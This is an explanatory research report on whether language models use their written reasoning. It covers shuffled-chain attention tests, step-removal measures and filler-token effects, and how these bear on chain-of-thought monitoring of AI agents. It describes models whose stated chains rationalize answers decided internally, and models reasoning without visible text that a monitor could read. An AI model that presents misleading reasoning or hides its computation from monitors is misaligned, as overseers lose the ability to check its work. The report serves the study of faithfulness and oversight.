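# Shuffled reasoning chains and attention measurements as tests of whether language models use their reasoning steps

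## What the tests try to establish

A language model produces text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. Many models write out reasoning before answering a problem. Wei, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models*, defined this text, the chain of thought, as a series of intermediate natural-language steps that lead to the final output. In one of their examples, a cafeteria has 23 apples, uses 20 for lunch and buys 6 more. The model answered 27 when prompted to answer directly. After seeing a worked example of step-by-step reasoning, it wrote that 23 − 20 = 3 and 3 + 6 = 9, and answered 9. On GSM8K, a benchmark of math word problems, such prompts more than doubled the accuracy of the largest GPT and PaLM models of the time.

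Researchers disagree about whether a model's answer depends on what its reasoning steps say. In *Measuring and curing reasoning rigidity*, Basu and Chakraborty (2026) removed one sentence at a time from the chains of 16 models and checked whether the answer changed. When the task was to judge whether a review was positive or negative, the answer changed in 88.3% of cases for OpenAI's o4-mini and in 0.1% for GPT-5.4. This test uses only the model's answers. Another test, which requires access to the model's internals, compares the model's attention to its real chain with its attention to the same chain after the sentences are shuffled. Researchers who use it treat the difference as a sign that the model processes the meaning of its steps.

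The dispute matters in practice because developers want to use chains to supervise their models. Companies now deploy models as agents that work through long tasks with growing autonomy, and a common safeguard is a second model that checks the agent's actions and chain for signs of trouble. In *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026), the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, warns that several properties this safeguard depends on are weakening. The technical report behind that post, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026), adds that some are weakening faster than the institute anticipated.

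One such property is whether a model needs to write its reasoning down at all. According to a Chinese news report on the AISI work, 凤凰网科技's *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026), OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved, without written working, problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes, up from about 6 minutes for the previous best model AISI had tested. In *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026), Wang, Low and colleagues at OpenAI expect chains to become harder to monitor as models grow more intelligent.

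*Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (Lanham, Chen and colleagues, 2023) introduced tests that edit a reasoning chain and check whether the model's answer changes. Using a 175-billion-parameter model and eight multiple-choice tasks, they cut chains short, inserted mistakes, reworded sentences or replaced the whole chain with rows of dots. Each edit targeted one way in which a chain could fail to reflect the model's reasoning. The paper also noted that nobody had an independent record of the model's actual reasoning to check the results against. This limit still applies to every test of this type.

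### Writing a chain and reading an answer out of it

A chain matters at two stages. While writing it, the model chooses each token based on the question and everything written so far. When the chain is complete, the model turns it into a final answer, a stage this report calls the readout. A model could need every step in sequence during the writing but only the last line for the readout. In the cafeteria example, the chain ends with 3 + 6 = 9, so the model can answer by copying the 9. Lanham and colleagues ran into this problem with their rewording test. Their model almost always stated its answer in the final steps, so they reworded only the opening part of each chain and let the model write the rest again.

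Chen, Liao and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Dense Sequential Chains*, separated the two stages. They collected chains on AIME 2025, a set of 30 hard competition problems, and gave each model its own chain back, sometimes altered. They then either let the model continue freely or appended the words "Thus, the answer is" to force an immediate answer. With intact chains, accuracy was nearly the same in both conditions. With the chain deleted, both models could still reason afresh in the free condition. DeepSeek-V3.1 solved 46.33% of the problems that way and the smaller OLMo-3.1-32B solved 28.33%, but neither solved any when forced to answer at once.

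Shuffling a finished chain tests how the model uses the chain to produce an answer, but shows little about whether the model needed the original order while writing it. If the model can write more before answering, even the result about how it uses the chain becomes doubtful, because a good answer may come from new reasoning.

### How a chain can help without describing the reasoning

A reasoning chain may improve a model's accuracy without describing how the model reached its answer. The extra tokens might help only by allowing more computation, regardless of their content. Early evidence was against this. Wei and colleagues prompted models to output only dots before the answer, one for each character in the relevant equation, and accuracy was about the same as without a chain. Lanham and colleagues also saw no gain from dots.

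Newer models, by contrast, can answer more accurately when meaningless filler, such as dots or counting sequences, is inserted between the question and the answer. In *Reading Between the Dots*, Brauer, Mayrink Verdun and Marks (2026) found that filler raised DeepSeek V3's accuracy from 54% to about 72% on questions like "What is the age at which Mozart died plus 93?", and from 31% to 61% on small systems of equations. In *Not All LLM Reasoning is Visible in the Chain-of-Thought*, Baherwani, Goldstein and Panda (2026) tested 13 frontier models on three tasks and found that many benefited, by up to 13 percentage points. They do not attribute the whole gain to extra computation, because inserted tokens also shift positions and attention patterns. The improvement cannot come from the meaning of the filler, because the filler was the same for every question.

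The model may also settle on an answer before it writes the chain. Esakkiraja, Akhiyarov and colleagues (2026), in *Therefore I am. I Think*, examined models deciding whether to call an external tool. A simple classifier applied to the model's internal activations could predict the decision, in some cases before the model had produced any reasoning tokens. Shifting the activations along the direction that encoded the decision flipped the model's behavior in 7% to 79% of examples, depending on the model and benchmark, and the chain often rationalized the new choice.

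### How attention works

For each token in a text, the model keeps a vector, a long list of numbers. At first the vector represents only that token. It then passes through a stack of layers (Qwen3-235B, one of the models in the filler experiments, has 94), and each layer reads the vector and adds something to it. Researchers call this running sum the residual stream. A layer has two main parts: a feed-forward network, which works on each token's position separately, and attention, which moves information from one position to another.

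Take the sentence "They bought 6 apples", and treat each word as one token. To represent "apples" well in this context, the model needs to bring in the number. An attention head does this by computing three shorter vectors from the residual stream at each position, using matrices that it learned in training. The query works roughly like a search term, the key like a label to match against it, and the value is the content that the head will pass on. For a position $i$ and a position $j$ at or before it, the head computes

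$$s_{ij} = \frac{q_i \cdot k_j}{\sqrt{d}}, \qquad a_{ij} = \frac{e^{s_{ij}}}{\sum_{m \le i} e^{s_{im}}}, \qquad o_i = \sum_{j \le i} a_{ij}\, v_j$$

Here $q$, $k$ and $v$ are the query, key and value, and $d$ is the length of the query and key vectors. The score $s_{ij}$ is high when the query at $i$ and the key at $j$ point in similar directions. The second formula, the softmax, turns the scores into attention weights $a_{ij}$ between 0 and 1 that add up to 1. The output $o_i$ is the average of the value vectors, weighted by $a_{ij}$.

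Suppose the scores at "apples" are 0 for "They", 1 for "bought", 3 for "6" and 1 for "apples" itself. The exponentials are about 1, 2.7, 20.1 and 2.7, which sum to 26.5, so the weights are 0.04, 0.10, 0.76 and 0.10. The head's output is therefore mostly the value vector from "6". The model multiplies this output by one more matrix and adds the result to the residual stream at "apples", which now carries the number as well as the noun. Each layer has many heads, each with its own matrices. Another head might give most of its weight to "bought".

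The sums run only over positions up to $i$, because attention at each position covers only that token and earlier ones. The position of "6" therefore receives nothing from "apples". Likewise, a step in a chain can draw only on earlier steps. Shuffling the steps therefore changes both their locations and what the residual stream holds there, since each step now follows different text.

The three formulas do not include the distance between tokens, so models need another way to encode position. Many current models rotate each query and key by an angle that depends on the token's position, which makes the score depend on the distance between two tokens as well as their content. Moving a sentence can therefore change the attention it receives even if its words stay the same.

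This architecture also supports the best argument for reading chains. Within one pass, information travels up through the layers and forward to later positions, but it cannot return to a lower layer. If a calculation has too many consecutive steps for the layers to complete, the model has to write intermediate results as tokens and read them back as input. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025) concludes that long serial reasoning must pass through the chain. The argument covers only problems with more serial steps than the layers can handle, and the AISI result on unwritten mathematics suggests that this threshold is rising.

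### Four claims inside one

The statement that a model "semantically processes its steps" can mean at least four things, which ask progressively more of the evidence.

The weakest claim is that the model's attention heads attend to the chain when it produces its answer. The softmax gives every visible token some weight, so this is always literally true, and testing it requires a threshold or a comparison text. A share of attention near zero on the chain in every head and layer would refute it. Passing the test proves little about whether the model uses the chain's meaning, as the filler experiments show. In DeepSeek V3 without filler, attention from the answer position to the question peaked at 15.8%, in layer 40. With filler, it fell to 3–4% in that layer, while the dots used as filler received 13% when there were 10 of them and 18% when there were 100. Brauer and colleagues could also recover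 intermediate results of the calculation from the residual stream at the dots, so the model was attending to positions that held useful information even though their text was meaningless.

A content claim is stronger, holding that a change in a step's content changes the answer. Refuting it would require editing steps in ways that should alter the conclusion, forcing an immediate answer and finding the answer unchanged. By this standard, results vary widely between tasks. When Lanham and colleagues cut chains short, the answer changed more than 60% of the time on AQuA, a set of algebra word problems, and less than 10% of the time on three sets of school science questions. Their test with inserted mistakes ranked the tasks in almost the same order. In that test, however, the model wrote the rest of the chain after the mistake, so the results mix the mistake's effect on later steps with its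 effect on how the model gets an answer from the chain.

Content dependence can also be very shallow. If an experimenter changes the last line of the apple chain to 3 + 6 = 11 and the model answers 11, the result supports the content claim, but the model may only have copied the number.

The order claim is that the same steps in a different sequence would produce a different answer. Stable answers under shuffling count against it, and this evidence is strong for the readout in mathematics. When Chen and colleagues shuffled the lines of AIME chains and forced an answer, OLMo-3.1-32B's accuracy stayed at 78.00% and GPT-OSS-120B's went from 91.33% to 90.94%. A larger drop would have been harder to interpret, because a shuffle usually moves the line that contains the answer, and that alone would lower the accuracy of a model biased toward the end of the text.

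The strongest claim, the computation claim, is that the model computes its answer through the steps as stated. In the apples example, this means that the model adds 6 to the 3 from the first step. The computation claim does not strictly require the order claim, since a model could find the equations it needs wherever they appear. Replacing the model's internal representation of the 3 with that of a 5 would refute the computation claim if the later results did not change. Finding the answer inside the model before the steps that supposedly produce it would also be evidence against the claim.

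In *Reasoning Theater*, Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026) looked for such early answers in DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-OSS-120B. They trained classifiers to predict the final answer from activations partway through a chain, and compared them with a monitor model that read only the text. On MMLU-Redux, which mostly tests recall, the classifiers were accurate from the beginning of the chain and the monitor caught up later. On the harder science questions of GPQA-Diamond, the classifiers and the monitor improved at more similar rates. For DeepSeek-R1, the difference between their rates of improvement was 0.417 on MMLU-Redux and 0.012 on GPQA-Diamond. For GPT-OSS-120B, the difference varied less between benchmarks, at 0.435 and 0.227.

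An early answer of this kind shows that the information was available, but the model may still have used the later steps to check or revise its answer. The early answer is strong evidence against the computation claim only if changing those later steps also does not change the final answer.

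## The shuffled-chain attention test of 2026 and its results

Basu and Chakraborty's attention test is one part of a larger study, most of which used only the models' answers. The sentence-removal test gives their main measure, step necessity, which is the share of a chain's steps whose removal changes the answer. A step here is a sentence of at least 15 characters. Their second measure, step sufficiency, is the share of steps that recover the answer on their own. One score combines the two:

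$$\text{SLRC} = N \times (1 - S)$$

Here $N$ is necessity, $S$ is sufficiency, and SLRC stands for step-level reasoning capacity. Suppose a chain has six steps, removing either of two steps changes the answer, and one step is enough on its own to recover it. Necessity is then 0.33, sufficiency is 0.17, and the score is 0.28. Basu and Chakraborty describe reasoning as "decorative" when necessity is low and the model does about as well without a chain.

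A model can score low on necessity even if it reads every sentence in the chain, because chains often repeat information and removing one sentence may lose nothing. The researchers thought shortcuts were a more likely explanation for most of their models, partly because reordering the steps rarely changed the answer, but they accepted that only an analysis of the models' internals could determine which explanation was right. Their prompts also make the results harder to interpret. The prompt for testing a sentiment chain includes the review along with the remaining steps, so the model can classify the review without using those steps.

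High necessity can also be misleading. Nemotron-Ultra, a large model from Nvidia, had a necessity of 73.2% on MedQA, a set of medical exam questions, but an accuracy of only 26.2%, about what guessing among four options would give. If a model's answers are close to guesses, many will change when the prompt changes, whichever sentence is removed. Errors in extracting the answers from the text have a similar effect. When Claude Opus sorted news articles by topic, the study's software at first picked up categories that Claude had mentioned only in passing. Correcting this raised Claude's accuracy on the task from 27% to 86% and lowered its necessity from 73% to 3.5%.

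### How the attention test works

An early version of the study covered 10 models and measured attention in two of them, without shuffling the reasoning chains. Basu and Chakraborty later added a third model and shuffled chains to the attention test. They kept the test unchanged when they expanded the study to 16 models.

The attention test covered three models. Qwen3-0.6B and Qwen3-8B, from Alibaba's Qwen team, have 0.6 billion and 8 billion parameters. DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B (called "the R1 model" in the rest of this section) is a 7-billion-parameter model that DeepSeek trained to imitate the outputs of its much larger reasoning model, R1. The test used 50 examples from each of five tasks, including the math word problems of GSM8K.

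For each example, the researchers measured how much attention the final-answer token gave to the reasoning chain at every layer. They then shuffled the chain's sentences and measured again. They computed an "attention drop" for each version, and the test's result is the difference between the two drops. According to the researchers, this difference separates attention to meaning from attention to position.

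The test used models with 4-bit weights, a compressed format that takes less memory but is less precise. It also used a slower implementation of attention that makes the attention weights available for inspection. Compression affects the real and shuffled runs alike, so it should not by itself create a gap between them, but the results strictly apply only to the compressed models.

The test usefully holds length and vocabulary fixed, because both versions of a chain contain the same sentences. A longer chain tends to receive more attention because it has more tokens, and some words receive more attention than others, so comparing two different chains would mix these effects with any effect of the reasoning. The question is also the same for both versions, so each example serves as its own control.

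The shuffled sentences keep their meaning, however, so a model that finds and uses "3 + 6 = 9" wherever it appears could produce a gap near zero. A large gap could come from a model that merely favors the end of the text. The gap therefore measures how much the attention pattern depends on sentence order, and is at best indirect evidence about whether the model processes the sentences' content.

### Fifteen gaps and a threshold

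Testing three models on five tasks gives 15 gaps. In ascending order, they are 0, 2, 3, 3, 3, 5, 6, 7, 7, 8, 11, 12, 12, 15 and 19 percentage points. Basu and Chakraborty call a gap "semantic" if it is at least 7 points, and eight of the 15 meet that threshold.

| Model | Gap on GSM8K (points) | Mean gap over five tasks (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B | 0 | 2.8 |
| Qwen3-8B | 7 | 10.0 |
| R1 model | 7 | 9.8 |

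The clearest difference is between the smallest model and the other two. Qwen3-0.6B stays below the threshold on every task. All eight "semantic" results come from Qwen3-8B and the R1 model, out of ten tasks between them. Most reasonable changes to the threshold would not alter this pattern.

Individual verdicts are less secure. The threshold of 7 does not fall at a natural break in the data, since the gaps on either side of the cutoff are 6 and 7. There are wider breaks between 8 and 11, between 12 and 15, and between 15 and 19. Raising the threshold by one point would reduce the number of "semantic" results from eight to six, removing the GSM8K results for Qwen3-8B and the R1 model. Certainty matters most for these two results because math word problems are where a model has the most obvious use for intermediate steps. Each gap is based on only 50 examples, so a one-point difference is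 weak evidence.

The paper also describes the R1 model as having the largest gaps. This fits its wider argument that reinforcement learning on reasoning problems, which rewards a model for correct answers, makes models depend on their steps. But in the published results, the R1 model has the largest gap on only one of the five tasks, and its mean gap is slightly below that of Qwen3-8B.

The comparison is more favorable to the paper when each gap is divided by the drop on the real chain, because the R1 model's gaps are then larger than those of Qwen3-8B. With a gap of 10 points, for example, shuffling accounts for half of a 20-point drop on the real chain but a quarter of a 40-point drop. Both calculations are defensible, but the threshold of 7 points applies to the undivided gaps. Researchers who run a future test should choose between the two before they see the results, since which model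 ranks first depends on the choice.

### What the attention drop measures

Basu and Chakraborty never define the attention drop in their description of the shuffled test. The early version of the study offers a clue, because it lists the share of attention that went to the chain in "early" and "late" layers along with a drop for each case. The figures fit, to within rounding,

$$D = \frac{A_{\text{early}} - A_{\text{late}}}{A_{\text{early}}}$$

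where $A$ is the share of attention on the chain. If the shuffled test uses the same quantity, the gap is the difference between $D$ on the real chain and $D$ on the shuffled one. It is still unclear which layers count as early and which as late.

This kind of measure ignores how much attention the chain receives. A fall from 0.40 to 0.30 and a fall from 0.04 to 0.03 are both 25% drops, although the chain receives ten times as much attention in the first case. The figures from the early version are a real example of how this can go wrong.

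| Model and task | Step necessity | Drop | Attention in early layers | Attention in late layers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B, GSM8K | 55% | 20% | 0.39 | 0.31 |
| Qwen3-0.6B, sentiment | 8% | 25% | 0.42 | 0.31 |
| Qwen3-0.6B, MedQA | 3% | 33% | 0.46 | 0.31 |
| Qwen3-8B, GSM8K | 5% | 23% | 0.44 | 0.34 |
| Qwen3-8B, sentiment | 15% | 35% | 0.47 | 0.30 |

The authors concluded that Qwen3-0.6B keeps more attention on its chain when it needs the steps. But attention in its late layers was 0.31 on all three tasks. The drop from early to late layers differed between tasks only because early-layer attention differed, and early-layer attention was lowest on the task where necessity was supposedly highest. Qwen3-8B showed the opposite of the relationship the authors proposed, with a larger drop on sentiment, where its necessity was also larger.

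The direction of the effect is also a problem. In the early version, a large drop in attention counted as a sign of decorative reasoning. If a "semantic" gap now means that attention falls further on the real chain than on the shuffled one, the earlier logic would imply that the real chain is more decorative. Alternatively, a model may extract what it needs from an orderly chain in its early layers and attend to it less afterward, while continuing to attend to a scrambled chain. That is plausible, but it is a new hypothesis and conflicts with the earlier interpretation of the drop.

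Independent work gives some support to the old interpretation. *Reasoning Fails Where Step Flow Breaks* tracks how much one step influences another by combining attention with gradients, which measure how sensitive the output is to small changes inside the model. In several reasoning models, the deep layers gradually lost their connection to the reasoning text and relied more on the final summary and the last few steps. The paper treats this as a failure, and an intervention designed to counter both it and a related problem in the shallow layers improved accuracy on math and science problems. The influence scores are not raw attention weights, so they cannot be compared directly with Basu and Chakraborty's drops. But the findings make it harder to assume that a steep decline in late layers is a sign of healthy reasoning.

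### Reasoning training or model family

Even if the R1 model's gaps were clearly the largest, they would not show that its training was the reason. For one thing, the model did not go through reinforcement learning itself. *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning LLMs* (2026) explains that DeepSeek used reinforcement learning on the full-size R1, then trained smaller models, including this one, to imitate R1's outputs, with about 800,000 samples for the models based on Qwen2.5.

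The Qwen3 models also had reasoning training, so they can't serve as a comparison group without it. According to *Qwen3 Technical Report* (2025), the Qwen team trained its smaller models, including the 0.6B and 8B versions, on the outputs of larger teacher models. It then had the smaller models write their own responses and trained them to match the teacher's token probabilities on those responses. Both stages included responses with and without explicit reasoning. All three models in the test therefore learned from larger reasoning models.

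The R1 model and Qwen3-8B also started from different base models. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) lists Qwen2.5-Math-7B, an older model specialized in mathematics, as the starting point for the R1 model. A difference between the R1 model and Qwen3-8B could come from the training on R1's outputs, the mathematical specialization, the older generation of Qwen or the slightly smaller size. Comparing the R1 model with Qwen2.5-Math-7B would be better, because those two differ only in the training on R1's outputs.

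In the behavioral tests, two larger students of R1, one built on Qwen2.5-32B and the other on Meta's Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, had step necessity of 83.1% and 84.0% respectively on the news classification task. Because their parent models are unrelated, the similar results suggest that the shared training matters. Without the same measurement on the parents, however, it is impossible to say how much of this necessity was there before that training. Elsewhere in the study, reasoning by itself did not raise necessity. xAI's Grok-4 had a necessity of 1.4% in its reasoning mode and 7.2% in its non-reasoning mode.

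Qwen3 models also have two modes, and *Does self-distillation improve reasoning?* (2026) describes the setting that switches between them. In thinking mode, the model reasons inside a marked block before it responds, and in non-thinking mode that block is empty. Basu and Chakraborty asked their models to think step by step but do not report which mode they used. In thinking mode, a model may reason at length inside the block and then write a tidier explanation in its response, so anyone repeating the test would have to decide which of the two texts to treat as the chain and shuffle.

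### Which model needs its steps

An attention measure is more convincing if it agrees with how the model behaves when steps are missing. In this test, whether they agree depends on which behavioral figures one uses.

The early version of the study reported a step necessity on GSM8K of 55% for Qwen3-0.6B and 5% for Qwen3-8B. If those figures are right, the shuffled test ranks the two models in the wrong order, since Qwen3-0.6B depends on its steps but has a gap of 0, while Qwen3-8B takes shortcuts but has a gap of 7. But the 55% is doubtful because the study's table lists it as an average over small models, not as a measurement of Qwen3-0.6B. According to the study, the six small models run locally also had between 0.8 and 8 billion parameters, which would exclude Qwen3-0.6B.

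By contrast, a companion paper by the same authors, *ICE* (Basu and Chakraborty, 2026), provides the best behavioral support for the attention test. They tested the same three models on 50 GSM8K problems, removing random groups of steps that made up a fifth of the chain. They scored necessity at 0.08 for Qwen3-0.6B, 0.85 for Qwen3-8B and 0.80 for the R1 model. This order fits the GSM8K gaps of 0, 7 and 7 well, although three models on one task are very few points from which to infer a relationship.

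The two sets of figures come from different procedures, so they need not match exactly. Removing a fifth of a long chain does more damage than removing one sentence, and the companion paper compares results with random baselines instead of counting changed answers. Still, the difference between 5% and 0.85 for Qwen3-8B is large enough to change the conclusion from the model hardly using its steps to the model depending on them heavily.

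The size of the unit also affects the results. When Basu and Chakraborty worked with individual tokens instead of steps, the R1 model's necessity fell from 0.80 to 0.13, and Qwen3-0.6B's rose from 0.08 to 0.48. The companion paper recommends altering the text in at least two ways and comparing each with random alterations of the same size. The attention test uses only one kind of alteration, shuffling.

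### The side analyses

Basu and Chakraborty supplement the attention gaps with other measurements of the models' internals. One uses the logit lens, which converts the residual stream at an intermediate layer into a prediction of the next token, as if the remaining layers did not exist. In a model with 28 layers, the prediction settled at layer 7, a quarter of the way through the network. This fits poorly with the claim that the model uses the meaning of its steps to reach an answer. The model may have already had the answer, or it may have copied it from a chain that stated it.

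An earlier logit-lens analysis, with 50 examples per task, gave mixed results. On GSM8K, the answer token first entered the ten most likely predictions at layer 4 of 28 in Qwen3-0.6B, but only at layer 27 of 36 in Qwen3-8B. The researchers interpreted the early appearance as a sign that the smaller model already knew the answer. But entering the top ten is a weak criterion for arithmetic, because Qwen models split numbers into single digits. A layer that predicts only that some digit comes next could place all ten digits in the top ten.

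Another measurement used cosine similarity, which indicates how closely two vectors point in the same direction. The similarity peaked at layer 26, near the top of the network and 19 layers after the logit lens had settled. If the model engages with its reasoning at this peak, it does so long after the answer was available. High similarity also does not show that the model computed one vector from the other, since both may reflect the same topic or upcoming word.

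The paper also describes attention to the chain as "largely positional", which seems to contradict the "semantic" label. Both can be true if most of the drop survives shuffling and the gap is the smaller part that does not. The semantic part would then be modest, and its size would depend on how well the shuffle removes everything else that changes when sentences move.

Finally, they report that 29% of attention went to the chain. This number can't support any conclusion unless we know how much of the text the chain makes up. Attention spread evenly over all tokens would give the chain 50% if it made up half of the text, so 29% would mean that the model attends to its reasoning less than to the rest. If the chain made up a tenth of the text, 29% would be nearly three times its even share.

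## How to build a shuffled chain and its comparison conditions

Many of the ambiguities in the 2026 attention test come from missing comparisons, which an experimenter can plan before measuring any attention. A small invented problem shows what each one involves. A school has 4 classes of 12 pupils, and 3 pupils are away. Those present form teams of 5, and each team needs 2 balls. The school owns 7 balls. How many must it buy? Suppose a model writes this chain:

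1. The school has 4 × 12 = 48 pupils.
2. With 3 away, 48 − 3 = 45 are present.
3. They form 45 ÷ 5 = 9 teams.
4. The teams need 9 × 2 = 18 balls.
5. The school must buy 18 − 7 = 11 balls.

The numbers on the left are only labels and do not belong to the chain. The correct answer, 11, appears only in sentence 5.

### The unit to shuffle

The experimenter first has to decide how large the shuffled pieces should be. Smaller pieces destroy more of the chain.

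| Unit | What survives | What the shuffle destroys |
|---|---|---|
| Line or paragraph | Every sentence, and the order of sentences within each piece | The order of the larger steps |
| Sentence | Each complete statement, such as 48 − 3 = 45 | The order of the statements, and links such as "they" |
| Block of *n* words | Runs of *n* neighboring words | Most sentences |
| Word | The vocabulary, including every number | Grammar, and which number belongs to which operation |
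| Token | Fragments of words and numbers | Many of the words and numbers themselves |

Wang and Wei (2026), in *What Does Chain-of-Thought Contribute at Probe Time?*, shuffled sentences, words and blocks. Blocks of three words would cut sentence 2 into "With 3 away", "48 − 3" and "= 45 are", which separates the subtraction from its result. A token shuffle can even split 45 into a 4 and a 5.

Chen and colleagues shuffled lines, words and tokens. They also scrambled the words inside each line while leaving the lines in order. This complements a line shuffle because it damages the individual statements but keeps their sequence.

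Studies that use the same name for their unit may still split chains differently, since a line can hold one equation or a whole paragraph. *The Readout Shortcut* (Liu, 2026) split chains at paragraph breaks, or into sentences where there were no paragraph breaks. Automatic splitting also makes mistakes, for example by treating the point in 3.5 as the end of a sentence. *When Reasoning Traces Become Performative* (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2026) checked its rule-based splitter against manual annotation and reported an F1 score of 0.87, where 1 means no missed or false boundaries.

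### Drawing the random orders

Five sentences have 120 possible orders, and some barely differ from the original. Yu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *CRoS*, screened these out with Kendall's τ, a measure of how well two orders agree. For a chain of $t$ steps,

$$\tau = \frac{C - D}{t(t-1)/2}$$

where $C$ is the number of pairs of steps that keep their original order and $D$ is the number that the shuffle reverses. The original order scores 1 and the exact reverse scores −1. If the school chain becomes 3, 5, 1, 4, 2, four of its ten pairs keep their order and six do not, so τ is −0.2. Yu and colleagues accepted a random order only if τ was at most 0.3. They drew two orders per chain and left out chains with fewer than four steps.

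As a side effect, this filter roughly halves the share of orders that leave sentence 5 in last place, from 20% (24 of all 120 orders) to about 10% (9 of the 91 that pass). This makes the shuffle harder for a model that simply copies the last number.

The τ filter also interferes with a keep-end shuffle, which leaves the answer-bearing step last and reorders only the others. The order 3, 1, 4, 2, 5 mixes the first four sentences thoroughly, with a τ of 0 among them, but the filter would reject it because the τ for all five is 0.4. Calculating τ only over the sentences that can move makes more sense for this kind of shuffle.

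If each problem's chain is shuffled only once, the result for that problem depends heavily on which order is drawn. Liu drew five random orders for each problem and treated the average of the five scores as one data point. Counting the five scores separately would exaggerate the evidence, because they all come from the same question and chain.

### Traces of the old order

A shuffled chain can still carry marks of its original order, most obviously step numbers. Liu shuffled chains that a small Qwen model had written as numbered lists. In 79.6% of the errors, the model continued the list instead of giving an answer. Counting these formatting errors as reasoning failures would be a mistake. Deleting the step numbers from both the real and shuffled chains avoids this problem and keeps order as the only difference between them. Renumbering the shuffled steps from 1 would make the wrong order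 look correct.

Words such as "therefore", "next" and "they" are harder to handle, because deleting them changes the sentences. In the school chain, "They form 45 ÷ 5 = 9 teams" refers to the pupils who are present. If shuffling puts the sentence about 18 balls just before it, "they" seems to refer to the balls, and a fall in accuracy could come from the confusing pronoun. The experimenter can rewrite the chain so that each sentence makes sense alone ("The pupils present form...") and use the rewritten sentences in both the ordered and shuffled versions. The experimenter then has to check that the rewriting did not change the model's accuracy on the ordered chain.

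A capable model could also work out the original order from the arithmetic, because sentence 2 uses the 48 that sentence 1 produces. Preventing this would require changing the content of the sentences.

### Four imaginary readers

Shuffling the sentences preserves the content of each one, so it tests the effect of order and coherence but cannot show by itself whether the model reads that content.

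Yu and colleagues see the main advantage of shuffling as preserving the chain's content. Deleting a step or inserting an error changes the information in the chain, so a different answer may only reflect that change. They instead measure how much a shuffle lowers the probability of the original answer, and treat a large fall as evidence that the chain contributed causally to the answer. A large fall shows that the answer depends on how the chain is arranged, but the fall could be small even if the answer depends completely on the chain's content.

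Four imaginary readers make the problem clearer. Each is a simplified model that must answer as soon as the chain ends:

- The copier gives the last number in the chain.
- The collector reads every sentence, but treats the sentences as an unordered set of facts.
- The follower reads the sentences in sequence and needs each one to build on the one before.
- The ignorer answers from the question alone.

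Four conditions are enough to distinguish the readers. The first two are a full shuffle (3, 5, 1, 4, 2) and a keep-end shuffle (3, 1, 4, 2, 5). The third is an altered chain in which sentence 1 states that 4 × 12 = 53, the next three sentences carry the error forward to 50 pupils, 10 teams and 20 balls, and sentence 5 is unchanged. The fourth is a chain that comes from another problem and ends in 36. The table shows how each reader's accuracy changes, with its answer to the school problem in brackets.

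| Reader | Full shuffle | Keep-end shuffle | Altered numbers | Another problem's chain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copier | Falls (45) | Holds (11) | Holds (11) | Falls (36) |
| Collector | Holds (11) | Holds (11) | Falls (13) | Falls (a guess) |
| Follower | Falls (a guess) | Falls (a guess) | Falls (13) | Falls (a guess) |
| Ignorer | No change | No change | No change | No change |

The answer is 13 if the collector and the follower rely on the four altered sentences rather than the fifth, and subtract the school's 7 balls from 20.

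With the full shuffle alone, the copier and the follower both fail, while the collector and the ignorer are both unaffected, so either result could come from a reader that uses the content of the steps or from one that does not. Adding the keep-end shuffle separates the copier from the follower, and altering the numbers separates the collector from the ignorer.

The readers also differ in their attention when they produce the answer. The next table describes each reader's attention share (the total attention weight that falls on the chain) and how the reader distributes that weight.

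| Reader | Full shuffle | Keep-end shuffle | Altered numbers | Another problem's chain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copier | Same share, still on the last number | Same | Same | Same |
| Collector | Same share, which moves with the sentences | Same share, which moves with the sentences | Little change | May fall, since no sentence is relevant |
| Follower | Changes, in an unknown direction | Changes, in an unknown direction | Little change, since the order is intact | May fall, since no sentence is relevant |
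| Ignorer | Low, no change | Low, no change | Low, no change | Low, no change |

The collector's attention would count as "positional" and not "semantic" under Basu and Chakraborty's rule, because its attention share is the same for both versions, even though the collector reads every sentence. The copier and the ignorer would also have gaps near zero. Only the follower would have a substantial gap, and theory does not predict whether it would be positive or negative.

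Unlike these four, a real model may use different strategies in different attention heads, and it may copy a number when one is available and calculate it when none is. Moving a sentence also changes how the model represents it internally, so a real collector could show some gap, which makes the gap even harder to interpret.

### Free and prefixed answers

The predictions above depend on the model answering immediately, because a model that can keep writing may solve the problem without using the chain. Without a chain, DeepSeek-V3.1 scored 46.3% on Chen and colleagues' AIME problems when it was free to keep writing, and 0% when the answer prefix made it answer immediately. So if the model scored 46% with a badly damaged chain in the free condition, the chain might have contributed nothing.

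A fixed answer prefix stops the model from writing out intermediate results, because the next tokens have to be the answer. The model can still calculate within its layers, so it may solve easy problems anyway. Models that reason inside a marked block also need the marker that closes the block, which *Large Language Models Decide Early and Explain Later* (2026) describes adding before the answer prefix. Limiting the length of the reply is also sensible, so that the model cannot state an answer and then reconsider it. Liu allowed 32 new tokens, whereas Chen and colleagues allowed up to 5,000.

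Forcing an answer can make a model fail problems it would solve if it continued freely. Wang and Zhu (2026), in *The Detection-Extraction Gap*, cut chains short and compared forced answers with free continuations, using Qwen3-32B in thinking mode on 500 math problems. After the first 10% of a chain, at least six of eight free continuations were correct on 70% of the problems, but forced answers were correct on only 34%. In one case, the forced answer was 4, the result of the first step, when the correct answer was 256. Wang and Zhu conclude that the model already had answers it could not yet state. But free continuation also gives the model time to work out the rest, so the difference does not necessarily mean that the answer was already there.

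The gap shrank to less than 5 points once the model had 70% of the chain, so the prefix should do little harm after a complete chain in its original order. A shuffled chain may behave more like an unfinished one because it can end on an intermediate result. If the school chain ends with "45 are present", the model may answer 45 even though it could have found 11 with a more natural ending.

### The comparison conditions

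The ceiling is the model's accuracy when it receives the intact chain again, in the same format and with the same prefix as the shuffled version. In the school problem, the model would receive sentences 1 to 5 in order and should answer 11. The model's original accuracy is a poor substitute because the new format can itself cause errors. Liu gave three small models intact, correct chains for problems they had already solved. Qwen2.5-1.5B answered all of them correctly and Llama-3.2-1B answered 99.6% correctly, but Gemma-2-2B answered only 60.4% correctly. Assuming a ceiling of 100% for Gemma would wrongly attribute about 40 points of lost accuracy to shuffling.

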